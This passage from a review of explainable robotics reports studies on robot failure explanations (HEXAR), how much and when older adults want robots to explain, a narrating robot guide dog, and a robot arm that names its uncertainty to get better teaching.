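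The researchers staged 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the way or a person who refuses to help. Three versions of the task and three wordings of the question brought the total to 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with a version that ran all five explainers and merged their answers, and with a single language model that received the same information all at once.

| | HEXAR | All explainers merged | Single language model |
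|---|---|---|---|
| Named the real cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included something false | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Named the cause with nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 10.1 s | 7.9 s |

In one case, the robot failed to bring a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables driving. HEXAR gave only this cause. The merged version gave the same cause but falsely added that the plan was wrong because it skipped the kitchen. The extra context made the explanation worse, even though the explanation still included the right answer. An owner who believed the false claim might keep rewording the request instead of unplugging the robot.

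HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases, but the test suited it. Each situation had one main cause, usually in one part of the robot, and the researchers had built the explainers with such faults in mind. Unanticipated failures, or failures that arise between parts, would be harder. All the systems used a fairly small language model that runs on a home computer, and a stronger one might handle long logs better. Three of the researchers labelled the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and they rarely disagreed. The results show that the explanations were accurate, but not whether people would have understood or acted on them, because no users took part.

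### Saying it briefly and in time

Even an accurate explanation can be unwelcome. For *When to Explain*, Love, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) took a robot that fetches objects into the homes of eight older adults, whose average age was 82, and made it fail on purpose in two of five trials. The participants mostly wanted the robot to say little. One said, "Just let it go for the bottle and don't overwhelm me any further." After failures, participants wanted more explanation, especially information they could act on, such as which obstacle was in the way.

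Six of the eight older adults later discussed the robot in two groups, and some had changed their minds. One group now liked longer explanations because they felt a talking robot was company. The other group would have preferred no explanations, even after a failure. Eight people are too few to establish what older adults want, but these changes of mind are a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks people only once, after a video, what a robot should say.

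Timing matters most when the listener is moving with the robot. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a four-legged robot guide dog that describes its surroundings and movements aloud. A camera system detects obstacles, the navigation planner supplies the next stretch of the route, and a language model turns these into a phrase of about eight words. Twelve people, of whom two were blind or visually impaired and ten wore eye masks, followed the robot along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians in it. They tried three versions:

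| Content | Interval between calls to the language model | Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 3 s | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and route | 3 s | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and route, with a longer history of camera images | 2 s | 3.26 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, satisfaction differed significantly only between the second and third versions. Trust followed the same pattern (3.81 against 3.49), but that difference was not significant after the correction. Young and colleagues conclude that combining obstacles with the route at a moderate pace works best. The evidence is better for the slower pace than for adding the route, although the third version also changed the camera history.

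Sighted participants reported being overloaded by the fastest version, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not. These two may need more frequent speech because they can't take off a mask afterwards and see the hallway. One of them found distances in metres hard to picture and preferred "near" or "coming up", while some sighted participants wanted the numbers. A design based on the average of all 12 participants would mostly reflect the preferences of sighted people, who will never use the robot.

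Both also trusted the robot more because it sounded definite. One said that "it wasn't guessing". But the system sometimes announced turns that weren't there, and it didn't detect walls or support beams, which some participants bumped into. In the obstacles-only version, the language model received no information about the route, yet one example ends with "Continue forward safely". Satisfaction and trust were very closely correlated (0.949), which is desirable only if satisfying explanations are also correct. Apart from a short practice session, the study had no trials with silent guidance for comparison.

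### What carried over from explaining AI decisions

Several methods moved to robots with little change. HEXAR uses LIME for its pizza recommendations because that part of the robot is an ordinary classifier whose inputs are ingredients instead of income and debt. Templates work as they do in a lender's letter. Counterfactuals needed more adaptation. Wachter's method changes one input and assumes the others stay the same. That is a poor assumption for a robot that asks someone for help, because moving an obstacle may change whom the robot can see and how close it can get. HEXAR therefore generates its counterfactuals from a causal model of the whole skill. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà also generated counterfactual explanations in real time for people who met a robot outside the laboratory, where nobody could choose a good explanation by hand beforehand.

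Researchers had to build other parts from scratch. The loan model needs no record of what it did, because anyone can enter the same application again and get the same score. Nobody can recreate the exact situation a robot was in, so its designers have to decide in advance what to log. The robot also needs a way to judge when to speak, and some estimate of what the listener believes about the building and the robot. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) adds that a robot may have to explain actions it could have taken but didn't, or things it perceived but disregarded, which an ordinary event log would omit.

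Robotics research has been slower to adopt the lesson that explanations should be tested for whether they help people understand. Much of the work described here still relies only on user ratings, which can rise without any gain in understanding, or measures the accuracy of explanations without testing them on people.

### Naming a gap to get better teaching

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports a measured, practical result about the robot's understanding of the person. People can teach a robot arm by moving it through a task. Someone showing it how to carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at a distance of 10 cm one time and 40 cm the next. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it.

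The researchers express this by assuming that the probability of a demonstrated path τ is proportional to

exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

Here φᵢ(τ) measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. If βᵢ is close to zero, the product is too, whatever θᵢ is, so the demonstrations contain almost no information about how much the person cares. The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person had been attending to them. It then tells the person about one of these features, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

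Twelve people demonstrated to a real robot arm how to move a cup. They all knew that the cup should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. The robot either requested demonstrations without comment, first performed the task as it had learned it so far, or named the feature it was unsure of. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's learned behavior, as a share of the range between the worst and best paths.

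The result improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened by 0.018 when it made no comment and by 0.016 when it showed its own performance. These differences were highly significant but small, and they came largely from how the robot used the demonstrations. After the robot named a feature, the learning program gave the new demonstrations extra weight on that feature and little on the rest. Without this weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation worsened the result by 0.017, about as much as those in the other two conditions. When all three conditions used the same weighting, they did not differ significantly.

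People given the explanation overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the feature it named, whereas those who had watched the robot perform often misidentified the problem. The first group also seem to have paid less attention to the other features, so the main benefit was that the robot could interpret the lesson in light of what its teacher had focused on. The participants noticed little of this. Their workload was the same in all conditions, and five preferred the explanation while five preferred watching the robot's attempt. The researchers ensured that the robot always named the right feature, since a robot that named the wrong one would put the extra weight on the wrong part of the lesson.
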